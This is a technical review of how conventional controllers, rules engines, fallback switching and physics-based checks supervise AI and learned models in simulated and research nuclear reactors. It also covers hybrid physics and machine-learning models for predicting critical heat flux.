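Argonne National Laboratory tested a governor on a simulated 320-megawatt (thermal) reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Dave, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the design's three conventional controllers, which regulate the reactor's power and the core's inlet and outlet temperatures. Nothing directly controls the temperatures in the second salt circuit, which carries heat away from the heat exchanger. When power fell by 40 per cent at 5 per cent a minute without the governor, the second circuit's temperature fell by about 2.2 °C at the heat exchanger's inlet and rose by about 6 °C at its outlet.

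The researchers then added the governor and repeated the power cut. They set a minimum inlet temperature of 428.23 °C, a maximum outlet temperature of 474.43 °C and a maximum power change of 16 megawatts a minute. The governor first restricted the power cut at about 347 seconds, before the inlet temperature had reached its limit, because its model included the time a change in reactor power takes to travel through the salt to the second circuit. The inlet temperature continued to fall and settled close to the limit. At 700 seconds the researchers lowered the limit by 0.25 °C, and the governor immediately allowed power to fall further before restricting it again. The outlet limit never restricted the power cut, so the run tested only one of the two temperature limits.

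Dave and colleagues fitted the governor's model to data from 22 simulated changes in operation and chose 13 of 102 candidate quantities to represent the plant's state. Three of the 13 are concentrations of fission products that release neutrons after a delay. Nobody can measure these, so another algorithm estimated them from the reactor's power. In the tests, a much more detailed, non-linear simulation stood in for the plant, so the governor had to work despite errors in its own simpler model. The errors were largest for the core's inlet and outlet temperatures, neither of which had a limit in the test.

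When the researchers added sensor noise, the governor held the temperature further from the limit and permitted a smaller power cut, so that even the noisy readings stayed within the limit. The temperature noise had a range of 0.5 °C (three standard deviations), twice the change that the researchers had made to the limit. A designer who trusted the filtered readings could allow a larger power cut, but the filter might hide a real change in temperature.

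The temperature limits in this test protect equipment from corrosion and wear. Dave and colleagues state that the governor does not replace the protection system and that an operator can bypass the governor. They also list a fixed model as a drawback, because fuel use and deposits in the pipes change a plant over weeks or months. Regular updates would correct the model, but they could also leave the standard formula with no safe set-points.

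A formula with a single κ has another weakness when the plant has several set-points. If one of them has to stay where it is, κ drops to 0 and holds back all the others. In a separate simulation of a molten salt loop, Dave, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm*, used a variant that moves each set-point independently. It chooses the set-points v that minimise

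(v − r)ᵀ Q (v − r)

while keeping the plant in the admissible region. This is a weighted squared distance between the requested and the actual set-points, and Q says how much each one matters. The researchers asked for a sequence of flow rates and temperatures that would have broken two temperature limits, and the governor kept both. It also kept them when one limit rose by 2 °C over 800 seconds, which is a harder test than a falling limit because a single wrong set-point could break it at once. The simulation had no sensor noise and no nuclear reaction.

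In both Argonne studies the requests came from a script, so the studies tested the governor but not an AI whose requests pass through it. Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), from the University of Michigan and Idaho National Laboratory, used an AI controller in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The controller proposes a power level for a simulated 280-megawatt salt-cooled reactor, taking account of wear in its two main pumps, and schedules the pumps' maintenance. A reference governor checks the proposed power level against limits on pump flow and temperature before conventional controllers carry it out.

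The governor works within a digital twin, a model of the plant that the system keeps updating with measurements. The researchers tested the arrangement over a simulated year of operation, in a shorter run with frequent measurements, and after a sudden change in the plant's conditions, and they concluded that it is robust. However, no such reactor exists to supply measurements, so the same simulation code generated the data for the twin's models and stood in for the real plant. An error in the code's physics would have affected both the twin and the simulated plant, so the tests could not have revealed it.

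### Switching to a conventional controller

The Simplex architecture leaves the AI in control until the plant approaches the edge of its safe conditions, then hands over to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Grosvenor and colleagues trace the design to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Its three parts are the AI controller, the fallback, and short decision logic that reads the plant's state and selects which controller's command reaches the equipment.

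The decision logic has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the plant within all its limits. Designers therefore first work out the states from which the fallback can do this. The AI may stay in control only if its worst possible command, lasting until the switch takes effect, would leave the plant in one of those states. This test does not depend on whether the AI's actual command is a good one, so the logic is much easier to write and test than a check on the AI's reasoning.

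The following example is invented. Suppose that the coolant in a reactor must not exceed 330 °C, and that the worst command the AI can give would heat it by 0.4 °C a second. The fallback needs 5 seconds to take effect. After it takes over, the temperature rises by up to another 3 °C before it starts to fall. The sensor may read up to 1 °C too low. The switch has to happen at

330 − (0.4 × 5) − 3 − 1 = 324 °C

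In the worst case, the coolant is at 325 °C when the sensor reads 324 °C. It reaches 327 °C by the time the fallback takes effect and peaks at 330 °C.

Each extra second of delay lowers the threshold by 0.4 °C. If the plant normally runs at 315 °C, the temperature margin left for the AI shrinks as follows.

| Delay | Heating during the delay | Switching threshold | Room above 315 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
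| 5 s | 2 °C | 324 °C | 9 °C |
| 10 s | 4 °C | 322 °C | 7 °C |
| 20 s | 8 °C | 318 °C | 3 °C |
| 30 s | 12 °C | 314 °C | None |

With a delay of 27.5 seconds, the threshold would be 315 °C, and the fallback would take control from the AI during normal operation. An operator who needed a minute to notice the problem and take over would require a threshold of 302 °C, so a person could not serve as the fallback in this example. Designers can gain time by limiting how quickly the AI can act. If a limit on control rod speed halved the worst heating rate, the delay could double to 10 seconds with the threshold still at 324 °C.

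The calculation is reliable only if it assumes the right worst case. If a pump fails while the AI is raising power, the coolant may heat faster than 0.4 °C a second, and the switch will come too late. A sensor that sticks at 320 °C would prevent the switch. The fallback may also depend on equipment that has failed, such as a valve that no longer moves.

Switching between the AI and the fallback controller can itself cause problems. Many conventional controllers add up past errors to decide how far to move a valve. If the fallback does this while the AI controls the valve, the sum may grow very large, and the fallback's first move after taking over may be large and sudden. Engineers avoid this by making the idle fallback track the valve's actual position. They also have to prevent control from switching back and forth around the threshold, for instance by returning it to the AI only below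 318 °C and with an operator's approval.

A Simplex design needs a fallback that can do enough of the AI's job to keep the plant safe. This is usually possible for a temperature or flow controller, because plants ran on conventional controllers before AI. An AI that interprets camera images or diagnoses unfamiliar faults may have no such fallback.

### Safe region, effective region and operational envelope

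A single temperature threshold marks the edge of what is safe for the plant. It gives no indication of whether the AI is still any good at its task. Adelard separates the two questions by defining three regions in the space of possible conditions:

- The safe region contains the conditions in which the system remains safe. Designers derive it from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis.
- The effective region contains the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the system works well.
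- The operational envelope contains the conditions expected in normal use. It should lie inside both of the other regions.

To continue the invented example, suppose the supplier tested the AI between 295 and 320 °C with all coolant pumps running, and the owner sets an operational envelope of 300 to 318 °C. At 319 °C the plant is outside the envelope but inside both other regions, so the AI may be able to bring it back without help. At 310 °C with one pump stopped, the plant may be safe, but nobody has tested the AI in that condition. The switch at 324 °C would not react, so another monitor would have to check the pumps and hand over control.

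The AI would also keep control between 320 and 324 °C, where there is no evidence that it works. The fallback can still return the plant to safe conditions from this range, so this is not in itself a safety problem, but it makes poor control and unnecessary switching more likely. The owner could lower the threshold to 320 °C or ask the supplier to test the AI up to 324 °C.

In Adelard's scheme, the monitors should intervene when either safety or effectiveness is lost. The safe region is usually easier to define than the effective region, because it follows from an analysis of the plant. The effective region depends on tests of a learned model, which may fail at isolated points even among conditions it normally handles well. Adelard warns that owners will have difficulty if they cannot define the envelope completely or cannot tell whether the effective region covers all of it. A smaller envelope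 is easier to test and monitor, but the owner gives up some of the AI's benefit.

Some devices protect against leaving either region. Adelard's examples include interlocks on valve positions in a cooling system. Such an interlock limits what the AI can do to the plant and keeps the plant in conditions similar to those the AI learned from.

### Rules beside learned models, from Chosun to GURU

Rules and learned models can also work side by side without either checking the other. In 2020, Lee, Arigi and Kim of Chosun University in South Korea published a system for raising a reactor to full power, a process with many manual steps. They used if-then rules for the steps that simple logic could describe and trained a neural network by reinforcement learning for the rest. On a plant simulator, the combined system raised power from 2 to 100 per cent and kept the plant within its allowable limits.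 However, dividing the work this way does not protect the plant if the network makes a mistake.

GURU uses a rules engine as a barrier that checks each important action and its predicted effect before the action reaches a tool or equipment. The rules cover units, permitted ranges, conditions that must hold before an action, and hard safety limits. When several rules interact, the engine uses a solver to determine whether the logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. Depending on how serious a violation is, the engine blocks the action, lowers its priority, starts a fallback or alerts a person.

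Grosvenor and colleagues tested how much the rules contributed by switching them off in a system that generates the grids engineers use to simulate airflow. On 312 aircraft surfaces, the full system's grids captured 98 per cent of the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface. Without the rules, they captured 85 per cent. Removing either of two learned parts lowered coverage more, by 23 and 18 percentage points.

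The 13-point drop shows that the rules improved the quality of the grids, but the test did not count dangerous actions, so it does not show how many the rules would stop. Grosvenor and colleagues note that the test used an earlier grid generator and that they have not repeated it on the current one.

One proposed control design for reactors has three tiers. It is intended for a transportable microreactor with a thermal output of about 100 kilowatts. Operators would regulate the reactor's power with control drums, which are cylinders around the core that reflect neutrons on one side and absorb them on the other. In the first tier, a learned model suggests how to turn the drums. The second tier compares the model's predictions with the reactor's current state and rejects the suggestion if they differ too much. The third tier runs about 100 variations of the action through a fast, validated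 physics calculation before any command reaches a drum.

The physics tier would veto any action that broke a limit on fuel temperature or on reactivity, which determines how fast the chain reaction grows or shrinks, however highly the learned model ranked that action. If the reactor left its safe conditions, a conventional fallback controller would take over and alert the human supervisor. Only some parts of this design exist.

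| Part of the reactor work | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron calculations | Measured against published benchmarks | For the HTR-10 test reactor, a calculated multiplication factor of 1.01369 against a benchmark of 1.01310 |
| Anomaly detector | Prototype on microreactor operating traces | The anomaly score rose during artificial disturbances that the researchers added |
| Drum controller | Prototype in a simplified simulation | It turned the drums to follow a power schedule |
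| Rules that block unsafe drum commands | Designed | None yet |
| Physics veto before the drums move | Research target | None yet |

The neutron benchmarks support the physics calculations but do not test how GURU would use those calculations to control a reactor. Grosvenor and colleagues call the anomaly result a sanity check, and conventional detectors also flagged many of the disturbances. The prototype drum controller includes the temperature and safety limits in the score it gives each possible movement. It does not yet have the separate veto that would discard a forbidden movement whatever its score.

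## Checking an AI output against a physics model

A fixed limit can reject an impossible estimate of reactor power, but an estimate that is 2 per cent too low looks normal and passes. To catch it, engineers need another way to work out the power that does not depend on the patterns an AI system has learned from past data. They can use conservation laws, because the energy that leaves the core must go into the water and steam.

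The method depends on the kind of output. Engineers can recalculate an estimate, such as thermal power, from other measurements. For a diagnosis, such as a fouled heat exchanger, they can work out which measurements the fault should affect and check whether those have changed as expected. They can test a proposed action on a simulator or digital twin before anyone carries it out at the plant.

### What each check needs

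| Check | Speed | Validation range | Plant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating an estimate | A result before anyone uses the estimate | The power levels and flows at which the plant runs | Flows, temperatures and pressures from the same period, each with a known uncertainty |
| Testing a diagnosis | A result before anyone acts on the diagnosis | Normal behaviour at every power level where the check will run | Enough sensors for different faults to leave different patterns |
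| Trying an action | Much faster than the plant itself | The conditions the action could lead to, as well as the present ones | The plant's full present state, including failed equipment and quantities no sensor measures |

Thermal power changes slowly in steady running, so a new calculation every few minutes is enough. Trial runs need much faster simulation. Suppose an AI system has 245 possible responses to a failing pump, and each trial has to cover 250 seconds of plant behaviour. A simulator that runs only as fast as the plant would take 17 hours to try them one after another. Parallel computing would shorten this, as would simulating only the response the AI picks. But to try even one response in 10 seconds, the simulator has to run 25 times as fast as the plant.

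Many designers gain speed by training a neural network to imitate the simulator, but the network is another learned model and may be wrong outside its training data. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes a digital twin that predicts the power distribution in the core of the HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor. It also reports a finding that learned models may need retraining for each new reactor condition, which would rule out using them in real time.

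A trial run also has to start from the plant's current condition, including any wear. In their simulated salt-cooled reactor, Lim and colleagues assumed that the primary pumps lose 10 per cent of their head (the pressure they add to the coolant) in about a year and a half. A simulator still set up for new pumps would predict too much coolant flow and too low a core temperature.

### The comparison rule

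Two estimates of the same quantity almost never match exactly, so engineers need a rule for how large a difference to accept. A common one accepts the AI's estimate if

|x_AI − x_phys| ≤ k × √(σ_AI² + σ_phys²)

Here x_AI and x_phys are the estimates from the AI and the physics model, and σ_AI and σ_phys are the standard deviations of the errors in those estimates. The vertical bars mean the absolute value of the difference. The owner chooses k, the number of combined standard deviations to tolerate.

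The square root is there because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add. If the errors are also normally distributed with a mean of zero, a test with k = 2 rejects about 5 per cent of sound pairs of estimates, and one with k = 3 rejects about 0.3 per cent. A smaller k catches more errors but causes more false alarms.

The rule is only as reliable as the uncertainties it uses. An AI estimate with a stated standard deviation of 100 megawatts (MW) could differ from the physics estimate by 200 MW and still pass with k = 2, so the owner also needs to set a ceiling on σ_AI. The AI can also understate σ_AI. Grosvenor and colleagues, who designed the GURU system, point out that a learned model's uncertainty estimates get worse on unfamiliar data, which is where an independent check matters most.

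If the two errors have a common cause, the variances no longer simply add. The combined standard deviation becomes

√(σ_AI² + σ_phys² − 2ρσ_AIσ_phys)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors, from −1 to 1. With a positive correlation, part of the error is the same in both estimates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The test then has to be stricter, and it still cannot detect the part that cancelled.

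### A worked heat balance

All the figures in this example are invented. A plant's thermal power is the feedwater flow multiplied by the enthalpy rise, which is the heat that each kilogram of water takes up on its way to becoming steam:

1,650 kg/s × 1,820 kJ/kg = 3,003,000 kJ/s = 3,003 MW

Suppose that 3,003 MW is also the licensed limit, so the plant has no room to increase power according to its instruments. An AI system then reports that the flow meter reads 1.5 per cent high, which can happen when deposits build up inside the meter. If so, the real flow would be about 1,625 kg/s and the real power 2,958 MW, with a standard deviation of 12 MW. Engineers make a separate estimate from turbine-side measurements and get 2,990 MW, with a standard deviation of 16 MW.

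The estimates differ by 32 MW, which is 1.6 times their combined standard deviation of √(12² + 16²) = 20 MW. With k = 2 the threshold is 40 MW, so the AI's estimate passes even though the two estimates support very different decisions.

| Basis for the decision | Estimated power | Increase that would reach 3,003 MW | Real power afterwards if the other estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI estimate | 2,958 MW | 45 MW | 3,035 MW |
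| Separate estimate | 2,990 MW | 13 MW | 2,971 MW |

Operators are safer relying on the higher estimate. If the AI was right, the reactor stays 32 MW below its limit and the owner loses some electricity sales. Relying on the AI when it is wrong could put the reactor 32 MW above the limit.

The test shows only that the difference is small enough for ordinary error to explain it. It would have accepted any AI estimate from 2,950 to 3,030 MW. If the real power were 2,990 MW and the AI read 32 MW low on average, its estimate would still pass about two times in three with the stated random errors. The two estimates could also be wrong together, for example if they used the same faulty thermometer.

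The result also depends on assuming that the errors are independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation would fall to 14.4 MW. The 32 MW difference would then be 2.2 combined standard deviations, and the AI's estimate would fail the check.

An engineer could instead average the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller stated error. The result is about 2,970 MW, which would allow an increase of 33 MW. The AI's estimate gets 64 per cent of the weight, so the increase would depend largely on the AI's own estimate of its error.

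A more cautious owner would allow for error in the higher estimate too. Adding two standard deviations to 2,990 MW gives 3,022 MW, which is above the limit, so the owner would not allow any increase until technicians had tested the flow meter. Nuclear News reports that the RegLab participants stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers for this kind of use.

### Testing a diagnosis with PRO-AID

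Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic tool PRO-AID looks for measurements that a healthy plant could not produce together. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat that the hot stream loses should equal the heat that the cold stream gains. The difference between the two is called a residual:

r = ṁ_h × c × (T_h,in − T_h,out) − ṁ_c × c × (T_c,out − T_c,in)

The symbols ṁ_h and ṁ_c are the hot and cold flows, c is the heat capacity of the fluid, and the four T values are the temperatures of each stream as it enters and leaves the exchanger. If the sensors and the exchanger are healthy, r stays near zero apart from noise and small heat losses. A large residual shows that something is wrong, but any of the six measurements could be responsible.

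PRO-AID narrows this down by calculating several residuals that depend on different sensors and components. Each fault should disturb only some of them, which gives it a signature. Where a sensor is missing, the tool can calculate the value from conservation laws and use the result as a virtual sensor. Engineers fit some of the parameters in the component models to plant data.

In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) tested PRO-AID on a liquid-sodium loop at Argonne that has no reactor. The loop purifies sodium by cooling it until impurities come out, and a heat exchanger called an economiser recovers some of the heat. About 500 seconds into the test, operators added 10 °C to the thermometer reading at the economiser's hot outlet. Five residuals responded about a minute later, because PRO-AID is designed to wait until a residual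 is too large to be explained by noise.

All five residuals depended on the altered thermometer. Each of the other three thermometers was not used in one of the five, so a fault in any of them would not have explained the whole pattern. The two flow values were used in all five, so only residuals that stayed near zero could rule them out. PRO-AID matched the pattern to only one of the nine faults on its list, which was the correct one.

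The same residuals could test a learned model's diagnosis. Suppose an AI had diagnosed fouling in the economiser. Fouling reduces the heat transferred between the streams, but the heat one stream loses should still match the heat the other gains. In the test, the heat-balance residual responded, which would have contradicted that diagnosis.

Dave and colleagues used AI only to explain PRO-AID's diagnosis. Their system gave GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, PRO-AID's findings and a list of the sensors, the possible faults and the residuals that each fault should disturb. Operators could then ask questions in ordinary language. GPT-4 cannot change the diagnosis, but its explanation can still mislead an operator.

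Some of the model's answers were weak. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, the model's answer was in effect that their signatures did not match, without discussing each fault. The model also concluded correctly that a thermometer was working normally, but it described the thermometer's readings as increasingly inconsistent, which did not support that conclusion.

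The demonstration covered one sensor fault of one size. It did not measure PRO-AID's false alarm rate or test whether it can separate two simultaneous faults. *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control* (2025), a slide presentation, proposes residual-based diagnosis as part of an autonomous control system. That system would need to tell sensor faults from component faults, because it should ignore a bad reading but respond to a failing pump.

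### Trying an action first with NAMAC

North Carolina State University and its partners developed the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) to recommend actions to reactor operators. Its developers call its main parts digital twins, but the two that estimate and predict temperatures are neural networks. They were trained on data from GOTHIC, a physics simulator, which also supplied their readings in the tests. The simulated plant was Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a former sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho with two main coolant pumps.

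When one pump starts to fail, NAMAC works through a cycle:

1. A diagnosis network estimates the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel, which no sensor measures, from sodium temperatures in three places.
2. The system lists the ways in which the healthy pump could speed up to compensate.
3. A prediction network forecasts the effect of each option.
4. The system ranks the options and recommends the best one, or a reactor trip if none is acceptable.
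5. After the action, a discrepancy checker compares the forecast with what happened.

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, tested the first version of the system, NAMAC, on one fault, in which a pump lost half its speed over 50 seconds. They trained the networks on 1,024 simulated runs of 200 seconds each. Ten seconds after the fault began, NAMAC recommended raising the other pump to 150 per cent of its normal speed at once.

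| | Highest fuel temperature |
|---|---|
| Limit set for the test | 685 °C |
| No action | 698.8 °C |
| NAMAC's advice, as predicted | 664.1 °C |
| NAMAC's advice, as simulated by GOTHIC | 655.5 °C |

NAMAC's advice kept the fuel below the limit, and its prediction erred on the cautious side by 8.6 °C. But the diagnosis network was off by as much as 13 °C, and the predicted safety margin was 20.9 °C. When the pump slowed faster than in the training runs, NAMAC sometimes forecast a safe temperature for an action that led to an unsafe one. For these runs, the researchers had switched off the discrepancy checker, which they expected to catch such errors and recommend a trip.

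The next version covered a wider range of pump failures. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, increased the number of simulated runs to about 12,000 and used recurrent networks, which account for how readings change over time. The new version ranked the options by fuel temperature, reactor power and strain on the healthy pump. In one demonstration it found 245 usable options and chose a moderate increase in the healthy pump's torque, with a forecast peak fuel temperature of 608.7 °C.

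The diagnosis network remained sensitive to sensor noise. When Lin and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, less than half a degree, to the sodium temperature above the core, the network's typical error on its training scenarios rose from about 1.4 °C to about 14 °C. They still preferred it to the older type of network, which coped better with this noise but worse with noise in the other two temperatures.

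The tests also made NAMAC's task easier than it would be at a plant. The researchers paused the simulated reactor while NAMAC computed its advice, so computing time could not make the advice late. In the 2021 version, they supplied the failing pump's final torque, which the diagnosis network would eventually have to estimate.

### What the discrepancy checker can catch

The 2021 checker works out a discrepancy factor for reactor power and another for fuel temperature:

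ζ = ε / x₀

Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and the later values, and x₀ is the starting value. If either factor exceeds 10 per cent, the checker sends a trip command. Lin and colleagues chose 10 per cent for demonstration and did not derive it from a safety analysis.

In the demonstration, the factors for power were 0.60 per cent at 100 seconds and 0.88 per cent at 200 seconds. The factors for temperature were 0.48 and 0.43 per cent at the same times. The researchers then tried 46 pump failures. Three exceeded the limit, and in all three a pump lost all its torque at 10 per cent a second. NAMAC's forecasts were worst in these severe failures, and the checker would have tripped the reactor.

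The 10 per cent tolerance is loose for fuel temperature. At the normal peak of about 606 °C, it allows an error of about 61 °C, when the fuel is only 79 °C below its 685 °C limit. If NAMAC forecast a steady 640 °C and the fuel settled at 690 °C, the error would be about 8 per cent and the checker would not respond, even though the fuel was over the limit. A tolerance based on the remaining margin would avoid this. With a forecast of 640 °C, for example, the checker could act once the estimated temperature reached 660 °C.

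No sensor measures the fuel temperature, so the checker compares the prediction network's forecast with the diagnosis network's estimate. If both networks are wrong in the same direction, the checker can miss the error. The comparison of reactor power is stronger because the power reading comes from sensors.

The check can also come too late. In the demonstration, the first check came 90 seconds after the fault began. In the 2020 scenario, the fuel reached its peak after 53.5 seconds when nobody acted. A check at 90 seconds could not have prevented a peak like that one, so the protection system would have had to respond first.

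Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) later proposed a method for judging how much to trust NAMAC's networks when they work together, based partly on how well the training data cover the conditions in use. The method makes the reasons for trusting the system easier to inspect, but it does not replace a test against a real plant.

### A digital twin connected to a working reactor

Purdue University has since connected a digital twin to PUR-1, a small working reactor used mainly for teaching. PUR-1 was the first reactor in the United States licensed to run on fully digital instrumentation and control. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that combines physics models of the neutrons, heat and water flow with faster learned models, and updates them with live measurements.

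The twin cannot operate the reactor's controls because it receives readings from the control system through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. Its commands instead move a rod in a separate testbed in the reactor pool. The rod contains indium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, so moving it slightly changes the number of neutrons, and the reactor's detectors pick up the change. Researchers can therefore compare a predicted response with a real one while the control system stays isolated.

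Theos and colleagues set 12 requirements for a nuclear digital twin. The requirements include live data, synchronisation with the reactor, stated uncertainties, and forecasts long enough to evaluate a recommendation before anyone acts on it. By their count, NAMAC meets five of the 12, but not the four on live data, continuous updating, two-way communication and synchronisation. They report that most university projects rely on simulated or unsynchronised data, without the gaps, outliers and sensor drift found in data from a real plant.

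The design targets for the PUR-1 digital twin were an overall accuracy above 90 per cent, a 10-second forecast and simultaneous monitoring of at least five signals. Theos and colleagues report that the twin estimated the reactor's state and made short-term forecasts in real time over a full operating cycle, and that its results agreed well with experiments. This is stronger evidence than a test that uses one simulator as both the model and the plant.

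The targets suit small rod movements at a teaching reactor, but they would not be enough for the other cases in this section. The heat-balance example depended on a difference of about 1 per cent, and NAMAC had to forecast several minutes of falling coolant flow.

### When the AI and the physics disagree

A failed comparison shows that the AI, the physics model, a measurement or the stated uncertainties must be wrong, but does not show which. The plant's response therefore has to be safe whichever of them is wrong.

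When an AI estimates power, the response to a disagreement with the physics model should depend on its direction. If the AI's estimate is lower than the model's, operators can ignore it and leave the reactor as it is. Suppose instead that the AI in the heat-balance example reports 3,040 MW against the separate estimate of 2,990 MW. The 50 MW difference fails the two-sigma test, but discarding the AI's result could mean missing a warning that the reactor is over its limit. Operators could lower the power slightly while technicians look for the cause.

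If the residuals contradict an AI's diagnosis, staff can reject the diagnosis but keep the alarm, because the AI may have detected a real change and misidentified its cause. An engineer would then treat the fault as unidentified and start with the sensors whose readings do not fit the physics model.

A proposed action that fails its trial run should not go ahead. As with a veto, the design needs a defined next step, such as a fallback controller or a reactor trip. NAMAC follows the emergency procedure for Experimental Breeder Reactor II, under which operators restore the coolant flow or, if they cannot, shut the reactor down.

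Tripping the reactor after every failed comparison would be a mistake, because an hourly check with k = 2 would reject a sound estimate about once a day. When there is time to wait, designers can require several failures in a row before tripping the reactor, but repeated checks are less informative if errors persist from one hour to the next.

### When the physics model is wrong

Grosvenor and colleagues would give the final decision to a validated physics model. This rule is clear, but it makes safety depend on the physics model, which can also be wrong. If the AI is right and the model is wrong, the check rejects good advice. If both are wrong in the same direction, the check approves bad advice and makes operators more confident in it.

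Suppose the separate estimate in the heat-balance example is 25 MW too low because of an error in the turbine model. The reactor's real power is then 3,015 MW, already above the limit, yet both estimates suggest there is room for an increase. The standard deviation of 16 MW covers only the errors that engineers know about, so it does not reflect a mistake in the equations. Using the higher estimate protects the plant only if at least one of the two is not too low.

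Physics models also rely on simplifications that hold only under certain conditions. The equations for water flow in the PUR-1 twin treat the water's density as constant except where warm water rises. This approximation works for a pool with modest temperature differences but not for boiling water. Another of the twin's models, point kinetics, follows only the total number of neutrons in the core over time, so it can track a change in power but cannot show that one corner of the core is hotter than the rest.

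A physics model has to be validated for the type of event it is used to check. Engineers compared GOTHIC with loss-of-flow tests at Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which supports its use for pump failures. Those tests provide little evidence that it is accurate for a leak or a control rod fault. A program can test whether each input is within the validated range before comparing the AI's output with the model's. If any input is outside that range, the result should be "not verified", and the AI should lose any authority that depends on the check. The plant then relies on its fixed limits, its operators and the protection system.

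A physics model is also a poor check on a network that learned from it, as in the tests by Lim and colleagues. A trial run on GOTHIC would appear to confirm any error that NAMAC's networks had learned from GOTHIC. Learned models with physics built in can have the same problem if they share equations with the checker. Measurements from the real reactor, which does not follow GOTHIC's equations, could expose the error, but only after the operators have acted.

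## Models that combine physics with learning

Engineers can put physics inside a learned model as well as using it to check the model from outside. They have three main ways to do so:

- add a learned correction to a physics prediction
- penalise the model during training when its outputs break a known equation
- use a simulator to generate training examples or to score the model's answers

All three can improve a model's accuracy or reduce the number of measurements it needs, but the finished model's predictions can still violate physical laws. The most detailed evidence concerns critical heat flux, the heat flux at which fuel cooling abruptly worsens, because researchers can compare predictions with thousands of laboratory measurements.

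### Why critical heat flux limits a reactor

Heat flux is the heat that passes through each square metre of a fuel rod's surface every second. When water boils on the rod, small bubbles carry heat away efficiently. Above the critical heat flux, boiling removes heat much less effectively. In a pressurised water reactor, the bubbles merge into an insulating film of steam. In a boiling water reactor, where the coolant normally boils in the core, the thin layer of water on the rod dries out. In both cases the cladding heats up quickly and may fail.

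Engineers express the margin as the critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux. If a rod gives off 1,000 kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²) and the critical value is 1,500 kW/m², the ratio is 1.5. The lowest ratio in the core must stay above a limit somewhat higher than 1, to allow for prediction errors. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, note that critical heat flux ultimately limits many operating reactors. Predicting too low a value loses the owner electricity sales, while predicting too high a value is dangerous because it makes the margin look larger than it is.

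Operators cannot measure the critical heat flux without reaching it, so they depend on laboratory tests. Researchers heat a tube or a bundle of rods electrically until the surface temperature jumps, and fit a formula, called a correlation, to the results. Biasi and Bowring are two common correlations. The alternative is the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, which lists values by pressure, flow and steam quality (roughly, the share of the coolant that is steam). The user interpolates between the entries.

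Hybrid models treat these tools as their physics part, although the tools are themselves largely fits to data.

### Adding a learned correction

A hybrid of this kind predicts

y = f_physics(x) + g_learned(x)

Here x is the list of conditions, f_physics is the correlation or lookup table, and g_learned is a network's correction. Engineers train it in three steps:

1. They calculate f_physics for each past experiment.
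2. They subtract the result from the measured value, which leaves the residual.
3. They train the network to predict the residual from x.

If a correlation gives 1,200 kW/m² and the experiment measured 1,050 kW/m², the residual is −150 kW/m². For a new condition there is no measurement, so the hybrid model adds the network's estimate of the residual to the correlation's value. If the correlation is roughly right, the network has less to learn than one that predicts the whole value.

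Much of the recent work on these hybrids comes from Aidan Furlong and Xu Wu at North Carolina State University, Robert Salko at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Xingang Zhao at the University of Tennessee. In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Furlong, Zhao and colleagues used only dryout experiments for which both correlations were valid. They trained one set of models on 7,350 experiments and another on nine.

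Furlong, Zhao and colleagues then put hybrids into CTF, a program that calculates coolant flow and temperature in the channels between fuel rods (*Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, 2025). They tested the hybrids on tube data held back from training and on a separate series of British dryout tests from the 1960s. A third study, *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covered the annulus, a ring-shaped channel around a heated rod.

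| Test | Test cases | Correlation alone | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dryout in tubes, 7,350 training cases | About 920 | 6.9% (Biasi) | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Dryout in tubes, 9 training cases | About 920 | 6.9% (Biasi) | 35.4% | 6.1% |
| Tubes, in CTF | 2,458 | 9.0% (Bowring) | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| British dryout tests, in CTF | 224 | 9.5% (Biasi) | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Annulus, in CTF | 29 | 28.8% (Biasi) | 3.5% | 2.8% |

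The figures are mean errors, and each hybrid uses the correlation named in its row. With plenty of data, the hybrid is only slightly more accurate than the network alone. With nine training cases, the network alone is too inaccurate to be useful, while the hybrid is slightly more accurate than its correlation.

The hybrid's estimates of its own uncertainty were less reliable. When it was trained on nine cases, its predicted standard deviation averaged 1.9 per cent, while its mean error was 6.1 per cent. A hybrid with another type of network, also trained on nine cases, had a mean error of 9.6 per cent, worse than the Biasi correlation alone. Furlong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a hybrid will match its base model.

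Some of these comparisons favour the models more than they appear to. In the tube tests, the researchers excluded the 12 largest errors and the simulations that failed to finish from each mean. The annulus study had only 577 measurements in total, and all 29 test cases lay within the range of the training data.

The way a correlation is applied also affects its measured error. The Bowring correlation had a mean error on tubes of 9.0 per cent when solved together with a heat balance, but 100 per cent in the 2026 assessment, which inserted the local steam quality directly. The two studies used different test cases and treated outliers differently, but the gap is large enough to show that a hybrid's improvement depends heavily on the baseline.

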